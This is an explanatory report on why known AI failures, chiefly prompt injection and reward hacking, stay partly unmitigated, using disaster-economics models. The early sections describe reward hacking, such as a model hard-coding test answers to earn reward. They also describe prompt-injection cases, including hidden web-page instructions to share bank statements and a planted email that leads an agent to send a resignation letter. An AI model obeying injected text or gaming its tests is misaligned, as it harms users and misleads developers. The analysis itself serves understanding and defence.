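# Why known AI failure modes go unmitigated in deployment

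## What it means for a known AI failure to go unmitigated

Some failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are publicly known and still happen in everyday use. Security researchers have published them, and the companies that sell the systems describe them in their help pages. Each is a *failure mode*, meaning a recurring, describable way in which a system goes wrong. Companies leave such failures partly unrepaired for reasons that involve technology, money and judgement. Psychologists and economists have spent decades studying a similar question, why people who live on flood plains or near earthquake faults so often take no precautions.

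Claude in Chrome is a typical case. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sells this browser extension, which lets Claude read web pages, click, type and fill in forms using the user's logins. In its help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic warns that a web page or email may contain instructions the user cannot see, and that Claude may follow them as if they came from the user. Its example is a to-do list containing a hidden instruction to fetch the user's bank statements and share them. Anthropic describes its safeguards but adds that "the risk is not zero". It advises against using the extension for financial, legal or medical matters, and holds users responsible for whatever Claude does in the browser on their behalf.

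The company shipped the extension anyway, starting with an invitation-only pilot on 26 August 2025. Two days earlier, the software developer Simon Willison had predicted that nobody could build such an extension safely. Willison (2025) repeated the prediction on the day of the pilot's launch, but credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. In 2026 Anthropic released the extension on all its paid plans and let Claude act without asking approval for each step. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* bases the decision on tests by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Of the attacks that reached the model, 3.8% succeeded against Claude Opus 5 without further safeguards. With extra screening, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. If the 0.3% rate held in ordinary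 use, an attacker who got the same text to ten thousand agents could expect about thirty successes.

One can read this history as recklessness or as sound engineering around a risk that nobody knows how to remove. We need some definitions to choose between these readings.

### Agents, prompt injection and reward hacking

A *developer* trains or builds an AI system, and a *deployer* puts it to use in a product or organisation. Anthropic is both for Claude in Chrome, while a law firm that installs the extension for its staff is only a deployer. The difference matters because a developer can retrain the model, whereas a deployer can mostly only decide what to connect it to. Usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts a firm that adapts someone else's model as a developer.

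An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little human oversight. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how agents are usually built. A wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with the name of a tool to run, the wrapper runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model can reply to the user. For example, a simple agent asked to arrange a meeting with Alice and Bob checks when both are free, creates the invitation and reports back. The user might not see the steps in between. Whatever the tools return, such as a calendar entry or a stranger's email, becomes part of the model's input.

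*Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that makes the model act against the intentions of its developer or user. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched email as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), and no reliable mechanism enforces which part has authority over the rest. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports this explanation from a trade conference talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a harmless example from OpenAI's tests of its own browser agent. The testers planted an email in an inbox and asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email, treated its contents as instructions, and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

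*Reward hacking*, which can happen without an attacker, is when a model scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing the intended task. For example, if a developer rewards a model whenever a sorting program it writes passes five tests, the model can earn the full reward by writing a program that stores and prints the five expected answers without sorting anything. This is possible because the score is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in their evaluations more often than before, which makes it harder to tell from a test how a model will behave in use.

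### Documented, mitigated, contained, accepted

In this report, a failure is documented when someone has published it, others have reproduced it, and the vendor has acknowledged it. Requiring reproduction excludes demonstrations that nobody can repeat, and a vendor that has acknowledged a failure cannot claim it did not know about it.

*Mitigation* means any measure that lowers, even partly, the chance of a failure or the harm it does. It includes *prevention*, which stops the failure from occurring, and *containment*, which limits what the failure can damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Teaching the worker to spot liars is prevention. Capping the refund is containment, because it limits the loss even when the worker believes a lie. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all these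 measures.

These terms can be applied to real products, though a product may move from one state to another within a few months. Google's coding tool Antigravity, built on code licensed from Windsurf, was close to *unmitigated* at its release. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Windsurf in May 2025 and later found in Antigravity, including ways for injected text to steal data and run commands. Google then listed both as "known issues", which, Willison noted, made them ineligible for its bug-reporting rewards. Claude in Chrome is *partly mitigated* because its safeguards stop most known attacks, but Anthropic says that some may get through.

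Microsoft's design for agents in Windows aims to contain a known failure rather than prevent it. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) acknowledges that malicious content in a document can override an agent's instructions. Microsoft therefore gives each agent its own account and a separate workspace, and leaves the feature off until an administrator enables it. But an agent can still obtain read and write access to folders including the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop, so an injected instruction could do real damage there.

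A failure is *knowingly accepted* when someone with the authority to decide has seen the residual risk and goes ahead. Acceptance is a decision, so a failure can be accepted however much it has been mitigated. OpenAI made acceptance explicit with the warning labels it announced in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The labels mark network features whose risks OpenAI says the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. Users decide whether they are comfortable with those risks, but a user who uses a labeled feature can also expose colleagues whose messages are in the user's inbox and who have not accepted the risk.

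Disclosing a failure does not mitigate it. A warning lowers risk only if somebody acts on it, for instance by following Anthropic's advice to keep a separate browser profile with no access to bank accounts. If nobody does, the attacks succeed as often as before and do as much harm, although people who were warned can no longer claim to be surprised by them.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

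Four explanations compete, and they call for different remedies: research, cheaper safeguards, liability, or better decisions inside companies.

The simplest explanation is that no adequate fix exists. Fogel's point about the single sequence supports this for prompt injection. Rescorla writes that nobody yet knows how to secure agents completely, and OpenAI thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If missing fixes were the main reason, we would expect the failure in every company's product, including those of companies that spend heavily on preventing it and stand to lose most. We would also expect university researchers with nothing to sell to do no better, and progress to follow discoveries rather than scandals or lawsuits. Anthropic's figures seem to fit this pattern partly. On its current test, 17.6% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without extra safeguards, and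 16.7% still succeeded with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. The large improvement came with newer models and new screening. However, a crude fix is always available, because a company can take away the agent's access to email, files and the web. People who say there is no fix usually mean that no fix leaves a product worth having, which makes the explanation partly about cost.

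The cost explanation is that a company has a remedy but judges that it would lose more by applying it than by leaving the failure in place. In its pure form, this would hold even if the company had to pay for all the damage itself. Much of the loss comes from making the product less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, is a setting that cuts the routes by which injected text could send data out, but it also cuts live browsing, file downloads and the agent itself. Competition adds to the loss because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to have working safeguards that are off by default and offered first to the customers with the most to lose. Lockdown Mode fits this pattern. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026, extended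 it to personal accounts in June, and called it unnecessary for most users. We would also expect companies to tolerate the same failure in the agents they run for themselves.

That last prediction separates cost from *externality*, a loss or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $1 million a year and prevents $3 million in expected losses, of which the company would bear $500,000 and customers and strangers the rest. The safeguard is worth having, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure and give the example of fake intimate images, which harm the people depicted rather than the developer. They add that courts may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when developers, deployers and users all contributed to it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination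 Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the same reasoning to preparations for AI emergencies, where everyone benefits a little, a few firms pay, and each firm prefers to let the others go first. An anonymous expert described the problem as "privatized profits but socialized harms" in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists.

These arguments from incentives need evidence of how companies behave. If companies leave failures unmitigated because outsiders bear the losses, they should protect their own systems better than their customers' and first address the failures that hurt their own business. A new liability rule or insurance requirement should also change what they ship without any technical advance. Reward hacking is a useful check because a model that games its tests is a worse product, and paying customers notice. If reward hacking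 proves as persistent as prompt injection, losses to outsiders cannot fully explain why failures go unmitigated.

The remaining possibility is that decision-makers misjudge the risk, or that their organisation knows about it and fails to act. Rehberger argues, in an essay that Willison quoted in December 2025, that companies mistake a lack of successful attacks for security and drop human oversight because things went well last time. He calls this *normalization of deviance*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people coming to accept a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has followed. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, claim to find in AI companies the same mechanisms that preceded the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the break-up of the shuttle *Challenger* and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. *Unsafe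 at any AUC* (2026) adds that organisations can also misjudge a risk or fail to act on it when knowledge of it is scattered across a design process, or when engineers accept a component maker's assurance of low failure rates without checking it.

If this explanation is right, evidence inside the organisation should show that staff estimate the risk well below what tests measure, that they loosen safeguards after quiet periods without new findings to justify it, and that reports of a flaw do not reach the people who decide on release. Antigravity may be an example. Rehberger guessed, from outside the company, that the product had caught Google's security team off guard. Internal records showing that managers had an accurate estimate of the risk and released the product on that basis would count against the explanation. Anthropic's practice of publishing its own attack rates also counts against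 it somewhat, although a success rate in a test doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. The analogy with past disasters is limited because Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had failed. We can't tell from these cases how many other organisations, if any, had the same habits but never had an accident.

### The comparison with natural hazards

A company deciding whether to hold back an agent for more hardening is in a similar position to a household on a flood plain. Each faces a known hazard, a cost now, and a loss that may come soon or never. Disaster researchers have had the advantage of observing many households beside the same river. They know how well the protective measures work, and can eventually see, when floods come, which households had prepared. If an owner neglects a measure that works, that they can afford, and that would prevent losses they would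 bear themselves, neither a missing fix nor an externality can explain the neglect, so researchers can study judgement almost in isolation. Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther, who study decision-making, sorted the errors into six biases, including myopia and herding.

Lessons from natural hazards apply only partly to AI. Unlike earthquakes, prompt injections are aimed by people who adjust their methods. According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as a command planted in a Wikipedia article. One that outside researchers reported in 2025 read like an ordinary office email about a restructuring, and it worked half the time in testing. A quiet year is therefore weaker evidence about the next one for a company than for a town on a fault line. Reward hacking involves no attacker, but training strengthens whatever raises the score, so a model can come to exploit regularly a loophole it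 first found by chance.

The hazard also changes within months. Engineers estimate floods from long records, but a failure rate measured on one model may be out of date when the next one ships. Anthropic replaced its first browser test with a harder one once attacks on its newer models stopped succeeding. Mengesha observes that the institutions for nuclear accidents and epidemics built up trust and shared procedures over decades, and that there may not be time to do the same for AI. Rapid change can also justify waiting in a way that flood risk does not, if a better model will shrink the hazard within months.

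Most importantly, a known AI failure may have no proven safeguard. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that current risk-management practices work in the real world, partly because so few companies report incidents. Some safeguards have even backfired. Fogel described attacks that were made easier by lists of pre-approved commands, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. A company that declines an unproven safeguard may be right to doubt it. The comparison with households fits best when a measure does not depend on outguessing an attacker. A customer who handles payroll records in ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode off is much like a homeowner who leaves storm shutters in the garage, because that mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so data cannot leave through live browsing whatever the model has been tricked into attempting.

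## When leaving a known hazard alone is a rational choice

A homeowner who leaves storm shutters in the garage may have misjudged the danger, or may have worked out that a damaging storm is too unlikely to justify spending an afternoon putting them up. To tell the two apart, economists usually compare the cost of protection with the average loss it prevents.

### The expected-loss benchmark

Kunreuther and Heal (2012), in *Managing Catastrophic Risk*, write the comparison as an inequality. A decision-maker should buy a protective measure if

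C < pB × (β + β² + … + βᵀ)

C is the upfront price of the measure, and p is the probability of a disaster in any one year. B is the loss the measure would prevent if the disaster happened, and T is the number of years the measure works. The factor β converts next year's money into today's. At a 5% discount rate, β is 1/1.05, so a dollar saved next year counts as 95 cents and a dollar saved in twenty years as 38 cents.

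Suppose a company can spend $100,000 on a safeguard that removes a 1% yearly chance of losing $1.5 million. The safeguard saves $15,000 a year on average, so at a 5% discount rate it pays for itself in its ninth year. A company that counts twenty years of savings, worth about $187,000 today, should buy it, but a company that looks only three years ahead should not, because those savings are worth about $41,000.

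Either horizon can be right. If the company will retire the product in three years and cannot reuse the safeguard, $41,000 is the correct figure. But if the safeguard would also protect the product's successors, stopping the count at three years gives the future too little weight.

The answer is just as sensitive to the probability. At a yearly risk of 1 in 200, the safeguard is worth about $93,000, and declining it is sensible. For a new AI failure, nobody may be able to tell a risk of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 100. That uncertainty is a poor reason to decline the safeguard, because the risk may also be higher than the estimate. If 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 are equally likely, the average risk is 1 in 80 and the company should buy the safeguard.

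Lack of cash is a better reason to leave a known hazard alone. *Making America More Resilient toward Natural Disasters* (Kunreuther, Michel-Kerjan and Pauly, 2013) describes a family that could spend $1,500 on flood-proofing its house to avoid $40,000 of damage in a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 100. The work would save $400 a year on average, but the family doesn't have $1,500. If nobody will lend it the money, it has no real choice. If a bank offers a five-year loan at 7.5%, the repayments are about $370 a year, less than the average saving, so lack of cash is no longer a good reason to skip the work. A small firm that installs an AI agent may be unable to raise the money to fix a known failure mode, but the leading developers can raise it.

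Even a company that bears every loss and has plenty of cash should leave some residual risk, because each further dollar of protection tends to buy less than the one before. A known failure that sometimes gets through is therefore not, by itself, proof of neglect. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reviews Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of security spending, which implies that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss, and often much less, on the kinds of risk the model covers. That limit depends on how fast the returns diminish, and under other assumptions the best level of spending can approach the whole expected loss.

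### Losses that fall on others

Now suppose that customers bear 70% of the $1.5 million loss. The safeguard is still worth $187,000 to everyone together, but only about $56,000 of that goes to the company. A company that counts only its own money, which sociologists call an "amoral calculator", would be correct by its own measure to decide against buying the safeguard, even though it is worth nearly twice its price to society.

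However, customers who understood the risk would pay up to $131,000 more for a safer product, and the company could recover the cost of the remedy through its prices. A loss that falls on customers is therefore an externality only to the extent that they cannot foresee it or cannot judge the remedy. *Managing Catastrophe Risk*, by Kleindorfer and Kunreuther, describes this problem in house-building. A builder may know that an earthquake would do $25,000 of damage to a house when the buyer expects $20,000. The builder isn't liable and has no reason to mention it, and buyers who undervalue a stronger house won't pay for one. The damage can also reach people who took no part in the sale, as when a house slides off its foundation, breaks a pipeline and starts a fire that burns down the neighbours' homes. An AI agent can likewise harm people who had no part in buying it, such as those whose emails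 are in its user's inbox.

In the example, the company buys the safeguard once it bears about 53% of the total loss, so liability would change its decision if courts made it repay just over a third of its customers' losses. Courts can do this only if victims can trace the harm to the company, and Bengio and colleagues note that diffuse or delayed harms also weaken a company's incentives. Bankruptcy also limits liability. A start-up that has only $500,000 cannot lose $1.5 million, so even under full liability the safeguard is worth only about $62,000 to it.

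### When protection depends on a partner

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies cases where how well a company's safeguard works depends on what others do. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a careless partner. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta, and airline staff moved it between planes in Frankfurt and London without inspecting it at either airport.

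In the two-party version, each party faces a probability p of a disaster that starts in its own operations and costs L. An unprotected partner adds a probability q of a disaster that spreads from the partner. If the partner is protected, protection is worth buying if it costs less than pL, as it would be for a party on its own. If the partner is unprotected, the limit falls to p(1−q)L, because in a fraction q of cases the partner's failure ruins the party regardless of its own precautions.

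Suppose p is 0.01, L is $1,000,000 and q is 0.2. The most a party should spend on protection is then $10,000 if the other party is protected and $8,000 if it is not. At a cost of $9,000, each party should protect itself only if the other does. It is therefore stable for both to be protected or for neither to be, because neither party gains by changing course alone. Each pays $9,000 if both are protected, but expects to lose $208,000 if neither is. A party that protects itself alone expects to pay $209,000, including the cost of protection, so neither wants to go first.

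Other costs lead to other outcomes:

| Cost of protection to each party | What each party does | Best outcome for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| Below $8,000 | Protects itself whatever the partner does | Both protect |
| $8,000 to $10,000 | Does what it expects the partner to do | Both protect |
| $10,000 to $208,000 | Stays unprotected whatever the partner does | Both protect |
| Above $208,000 | Stays unprotected whatever the partner does | Neither protects |

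A credible promise is enough only when protection costs between $8,000 and $10,000. In that range, if one party can convince the other that it will protect itself, the other will follow out of self-interest. Between $10,000 and $208,000, each party would gain by breaking such a promise, so something has to bind them. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that if each party were liable for the harm it passed on, it would protect itself at any cost below (p+q)L, here $210,000. In this example, the ordinary externality covers a range of costs about a hundred times as wide as the coordination problem does.

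The model makes strong assumptions. There is a single period, and the parties are identical, care only about average losses, know all the probabilities and either protect themselves fully or not at all. Protection removes a party's own risk but not the risk of harm from its partner. A second disaster adds no further loss. This last assumption produces the whole effect, because if losses added up, the limit would be pL whatever the partner did. The assumption fits a leak of customer records, which an attacker needs to steal only once, but not fraudulent refunds, where every further failure costs more money.

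In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, q cannot exceed p, because a machine has to catch a virus before it can pass it on. With p at 0.01, one unprotected partner therefore lowers the limit by at most $100, from $10,000 to $9,900, which hardly justifies going without protection. But if q is 0.01 and a machine shares its network with 99 unprotected others, the limit drops to about $3,700.

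Kunreuther and Heal treat the probabilities as fixed, but prompt injection also involves attackers who choose their targets. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) extends their model to deliberate attacks. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) adds that a well-protected party pushes attackers towards others, so each party has a selfish reason to be safer than its neighbours. When the parties depend on one another only weakly, they can spend too much on security. The case for waiting until others act is therefore weaker when attackers pick the least protected target.

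### Developers, tool providers and deployers

An AI agent usually depends on the firms that supply its tools, such as a calendar or payment service, as well as on its developer and deployer. Rescorla describes such systems as collections of "mutually suspicious actors", any of which can make the whole system misbehave. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says developers, deployers, tool providers and users share responsibility for security, with users deciding which permissions to grant. It also warns that an agent's tools can give it weaknesses its developer doesn't know about.

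A travel agency might use a booking agent that relies on another firm's calendar tool. If that tool leaks the customer list, the agency gains little from having paid for a model that resists malicious emails. It might conclude that protection is pointless until the supplier improves its security.

That conclusion holds only for measures that leave the supplier's failures untouched. When Kunreuther and Heal wrote, one airline, El Al, screened the bags it received from other carriers. In the numerical example, such screening is worth $10,000 if the partner is careful and $208,000 if the partner is careless. A deployer can do something similar by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks. As the Frontier Model Forum points out, an injection that does little damage in a tight sandbox could expose private data if the agent has broad access.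 So an insecure supplier is a reason for the deployer to spend more on containment. The main objection is that a confined agent is less useful, and that loss belongs in C.

Developers have a different problem, because an improvement to a model protects every deployer that uses it, but the developer may collect only part of the value. Suppose an improvement costs a developer $100,000 and saves ten deployers $20,000 each. If the developer can bargain for only 40% of those savings in higher fees, it would receive $80,000, less than the improvement costs, so it leaves the model as it is. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a formal model with one provider and several competing deployers, and finds that the provider may invest too little even when the deployers would together be willing to pay for the improvement. Tsoy assumes that deployers bear the cost of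 accidents and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the analysis fits a chatbot that gives bad legal advice better than one that harms strangers.

Putting all the responsibility for safety on deployers can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that improves a product first and a deployer that finishes it. Suppose that without rules the developer would raise safety from 0 to 1 and the deployer would raise it from 1 to 2. A regulator then requires the deployer alone to reach 1.7. If the firms' shares of the revenue are fixed, the developer now does best by contributing nothing, since the deployer must reach 1.7 anyway, and the product ends up less safe than before. Minimum standards for both firms can avoid this. The effect is possible but not general, since it does not occur in Tsoy's model, which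 uses a different cost function and includes competition between deployers.

### Racing a rival

Competition adds a cost that the benchmark does not yet include. Suppose the $100,000 safeguard also delays a launch by two months, and a rival that skips it ships first and takes customers worth $150,000 in profit. The safeguard now costs the company $250,000 but is worth only $187,000, so the company declines the safeguard even if it would bear the entire eventual loss.

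But most of that $150,000 goes to the rival. If both companies added the safeguard, neither would lose customers to the other, and each would pay $100,000 for $187,000 of protection. Society would lose only two months' use of the product from the delay. If that use is worth more than about $87,000, shipping without the safeguard is better for everyone. Otherwise, the race is the reason companies ship without it, but doesn't justify doing so.

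A company acting alone has one good argument for leaving a known hazard in place, which is that fixing it would send customers to a less careful rival and so protect almost nobody. This argument requires evidence that customers would leave, and it fails if the company could launch on time by giving the system fewer permissions.

Companies may also blame a rival for decisions they would have made anyway. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three sources of the pressure to race: discounting of the future, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms that share a risk of disaster can race forever if the risk is low but do not race at all if it is high. Most prompt injections look like the low-risk case, because one stolen inbox does not threaten the company that built the agent.

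People do respond to competitive pressure, at least in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The researchers conclude that competition changes whether a risk is worth taking, so people may take it without underestimating it. The experiment cannot show how much this happens in companies, which also have to consider legal liability and their reputation.

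Competition can also improve safety. In Tsoy's model, rival deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts the same for many types of accident, since safety is often hard to separate from product quality, but argues that leading AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks. Competitive pressure is therefore a weak excuse for failing to fix reward hacking that paying customers notice, though it better explains why companies leave harms that customers never see unmitigated.

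### Waiting for a better fix

Delay can be rational even for a company that has no rivals and bears every loss itself. If it postpones the $100,000 safeguard by a year, it saves a year's interest on the money but runs the risk for another year, at an average cost of $15,000. Waiting saves money overall if the safeguard's price will fall below $90,000 by then. It also saves money if the hazard is about to shrink. For example, if next year's model will cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, the safeguard is worth only about $32,000 today.

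Uncertainty about whether a safeguard works strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to remove the risk completely or do nothing. Buying now loses about $6,500 on average. If a year of free testing will settle the question, the company can wait and buy only if the result is good, which is worth about $39,000 on average even after the extra year of exposure. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right but not the obligation to invest later. According to research reviewed in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, the value of deferring security spending rises with uncertainty and falls when firms share information about attacks.

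The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the company learns. A company that runs no tests and collects no incident reports knows no more after a year than before, and the delay has cost $15,000. If customers bear 70% of that loss, the company bears only $4,500 and will be too willing to wait. The argument for waiting also applies only to the uncertain, expensive measure. While a company waits for a model that reliably resists prompt injection, it can still remove an agent's access to payroll records and restore it later at little cost.

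An honest decision to wait includes a date or test result that would end the wait. Without one, the same reasoning can justify waiting again next year. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, emergency planners in New Orleans knew the city was in danger and agreed that it needed to prepare, but could not tell which investments to make or when. They put off the decision in what Kunreuther and Heal call the "usually false" hope that the right choices would become clearer or more money would become available.

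## Why households neglect known hazards: six biases and the evidence

In the 1970s Howard Kunreuther led a study of why so many people at risk from floods and earthquakes had no insurance against them. The team interviewed 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone parts of 13 American states and 1,066 in earthquake-prone parts of California, and ran laboratory experiments on insurance decisions. Economic theory predicted that such people would buy insurance, because a cautious person should pay somewhat more than the average loss to avoid a ruinous one, and should value insurance most when the loss is rare but very large.

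The homeowners did not behave this way. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the study, returned to it two decades later because the pattern had not changed. According to NSF's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997), most people were reluctant to buy insurance because they believed a disaster would not happen to them. Its price and the perceived likelihood of a disaster had little influence. A simple rule of thumb would lead people both to dismiss a disaster as unlikely and to pay little attention to how likely it is, although the two seem at odds.

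### Treating a small risk as no risk

Under the *threshold rule*, a person who thinks the probability of a disaster is below some level treats it as zero and does not consider how large the loss would be or what protection would cost.

Suppose a homeowner ignores any yearly risk below 1 in 50. The flood in the earlier flood-proofing example has a 1-in-100 chance each year and an average loss of $400 a year. This owner would refuse full cover at $500 or $300, and would still refuse it at $300 if the flood did ten times as much damage. Someone who compares premiums with average losses would also refuse at $500 but would buy at $300. A researcher therefore can't tell from one refusal at $500 which rule someone is using, and has to change the price or the size of the loss and see who responds.

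Describing the risk differently can also distinguish them. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, suggest giving the chance of a severe hurricane over 25 years instead of one year. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 becomes about 22% over 25 years, which may be high enough to get attention. (They give the 25-year chance as more than 1 in 4, but it takes 29 years to exceed that level.) An owner who already compares the yearly premium with an expected yearly loss of $400 learns nothing new from the 25-year figure.

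Some laboratory evidence supports the rule. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) cites an experiment in which many people bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. A low expected loss would explain a low bid, but not a bid of zero. In another experiment the paper cites, only 22% of participants asked for probabilities when evaluating risky decisions.

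However, people can look as if they have a threshold when they are only reacting to recent events. *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012) describes experiments by Aric Shafran in which people could pay a fixed fee to reduce the chance of a loss. Although they knew the odds, they bought protection more often against frequent small losses than against rare large ones. They seemed to be responding to the latest outcomes, which usually didn't include a rare loss.

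### Amnesia

In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Meyer and Kunreuther (2017) trace most errors in disaster preparation to six biases. The best field evidence is for *amnesia*, a tendency to forget the lessons of past disasters too quickly.

Standard home insurance in the United States excludes floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate cover through the federal National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP). *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) used NFIP records to follow communities before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007. It controlled for lasting differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. Compared with the year before a flood, policies per person were 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after. This modest increase then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish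 it from zero.

Homeowners who gave extra weight to recent floods could have produced the jump. New information about the hazard doesn't explain it, because most communities had decades of flood records and one more flood should have changed anyone's estimate very little. Gallagher simulated homeowners who used the whole record from 1958 onwards and could not reproduce the pattern. Premiums don't explain the jump either, because the NFIP sets them without regard to whether a house has just flooded.

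People might drop flood insurance in the years after a flood because they forget it, or because residents who remember it move away and newcomers know only the years since they arrived. Gallagher found mixed evidence for the second explanation. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, than in shrinking ones. But if newcomers were driving the pattern, insurance should also have jumped more after a flood in counties with a lot of migration, and it did not.

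Michel-Kerjan and colleagues tracked individual insurance policies and found that, of the 841,000 that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. The median new policy lasted two to four years, while the median length of residence in one home was five to six years, so they conclude that moving house explains only some of the lapses. The comparison is loose, because the residence figure includes long-settled households, and people who have just bought a house and a policy may move again sooner. Even when people stay in their homes, letting a policy lapse isn't necessarily a mistake, because, as Meyer points out, they may have bought too much insurance in alarm after a disaster and later corrected themselves.

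To show that people protect themselves too little, a researcher needs to know the right amount of protection. Meyer used a computer game in which this was known. In the game, 203 students and university staff each owned a $50,000 house on a hurricane-prone coast for three seasons. Partial protection against an approaching storm cost up to $500, and full protection cost $2,500. Players had no spending limit and could wait until a storm had almost arrived. Afterwards they saw what they had lost and what they would have lost without protection. When full protection was the best choice, they bought it 33% of the time in the first season and 50% in the third. Even in the third season, their combined spending and losses were 186% higher than under the best policy.

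The more a player had lost in the last storm, the more protection they bought for the next, but losses they had avoided made no measurable difference. Spending on protection fell after a storm that did no damage, whether the storm had missed the house or the protection had worked. This is discouraging for anyone who maintains a safeguard, because when it works, people don't experience the losses that would justify keeping it.

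Meyer shows how such cycles can arise from a simple learning rule:

Pₜ = αPₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)xₜ₋₁

Pₜ is the probability that an owner puts up storm shutters in year t, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to last year's probability. The lesson of last year, x, is 1 if a storm came and a smaller number d if none came, where d reflects how vividly the owner imagines the storm that might have come. Suppose a storm comes one year in five on average, α is 0.6 and d is 0.2. If the owner's probability of putting up shutters starts at 36%, it rises to 62% after a storm, then falls to 45% after one quiet year and 35% after two. The long-run average is 36%, even if shutters are worth their cost every year. It gets close to 100% only if the owner learns almost as much from an imagined loss as from a real one. Meyer's players learned even less than this owner, who learns from every storm, including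 those in which the shutters held.

The game has limits, since nobody could lose a real house and only three of the 203 players, chosen at random, received a bonus of up to $50 based on their results. But it rules out several excuses that real homeowners have, such as lacking money and not knowing what protection is worth.

### Myopia and inertia

*Myopia* is the tendency to consider too short a period when weighing the cost of protection against its benefits. Milch, Broad and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Science Perspectives on Hurricane Vulnerability*, looked for it in telephone surveys of coastal residents as four hurricanes approached between 2010 and 2012. During Hurricane Irene, the share of North Carolina respondents who had put up shutters was 10–18% in the first seven survey periods and 22–32% in the last two. Those who had not put them up most often said it was "too soon" (56%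 during Irene and 53% during Hurricane Isaac).

They may have been right to wait, since a storm can turn away and most people thought they had at least seven hours left. Waiting becomes a mistake if dangerous winds arrive long before the centre of the storm or the work takes longer than expected, and the researchers think residents underestimated both risks. Milch and colleagues also report that fewer than 55% of residents had put up removable window protection when Isaac and Hurricane Sandy were less than six hours from landfall. That figure probably covers only people who owned such protection. Of the 164 people in the Sandy survey who said the storm had arrived or was less than six hours away, only three had put any up.

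Evacuation before Hurricane Sandy provides better evidence. Almost 60% of residents in threatened areas said they would leave if ordered to, but fewer than 40% did once the orders came. Milch and colleagues suggest that leaving seemed sensible as a distant plan, but that its drawbacks became vivid when the time came. The researchers saw no noticeable drop in the number of people at home, which suggests that the result did not arise because willing residents had already left and missed the call. Only 7–10% of calls led to a completed interview, so the respondents may not represent their neighbours.

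Meyer suggests that the players in the hurricane game also showed a related tendency to feel a sure cost now more strongly than an uncertain loss later. In the game, the loss came seconds after the payment, too soon for any plausible discount rate to make a difference. If Meyer is right, the certainty of the cost matters more than the length of the delay.

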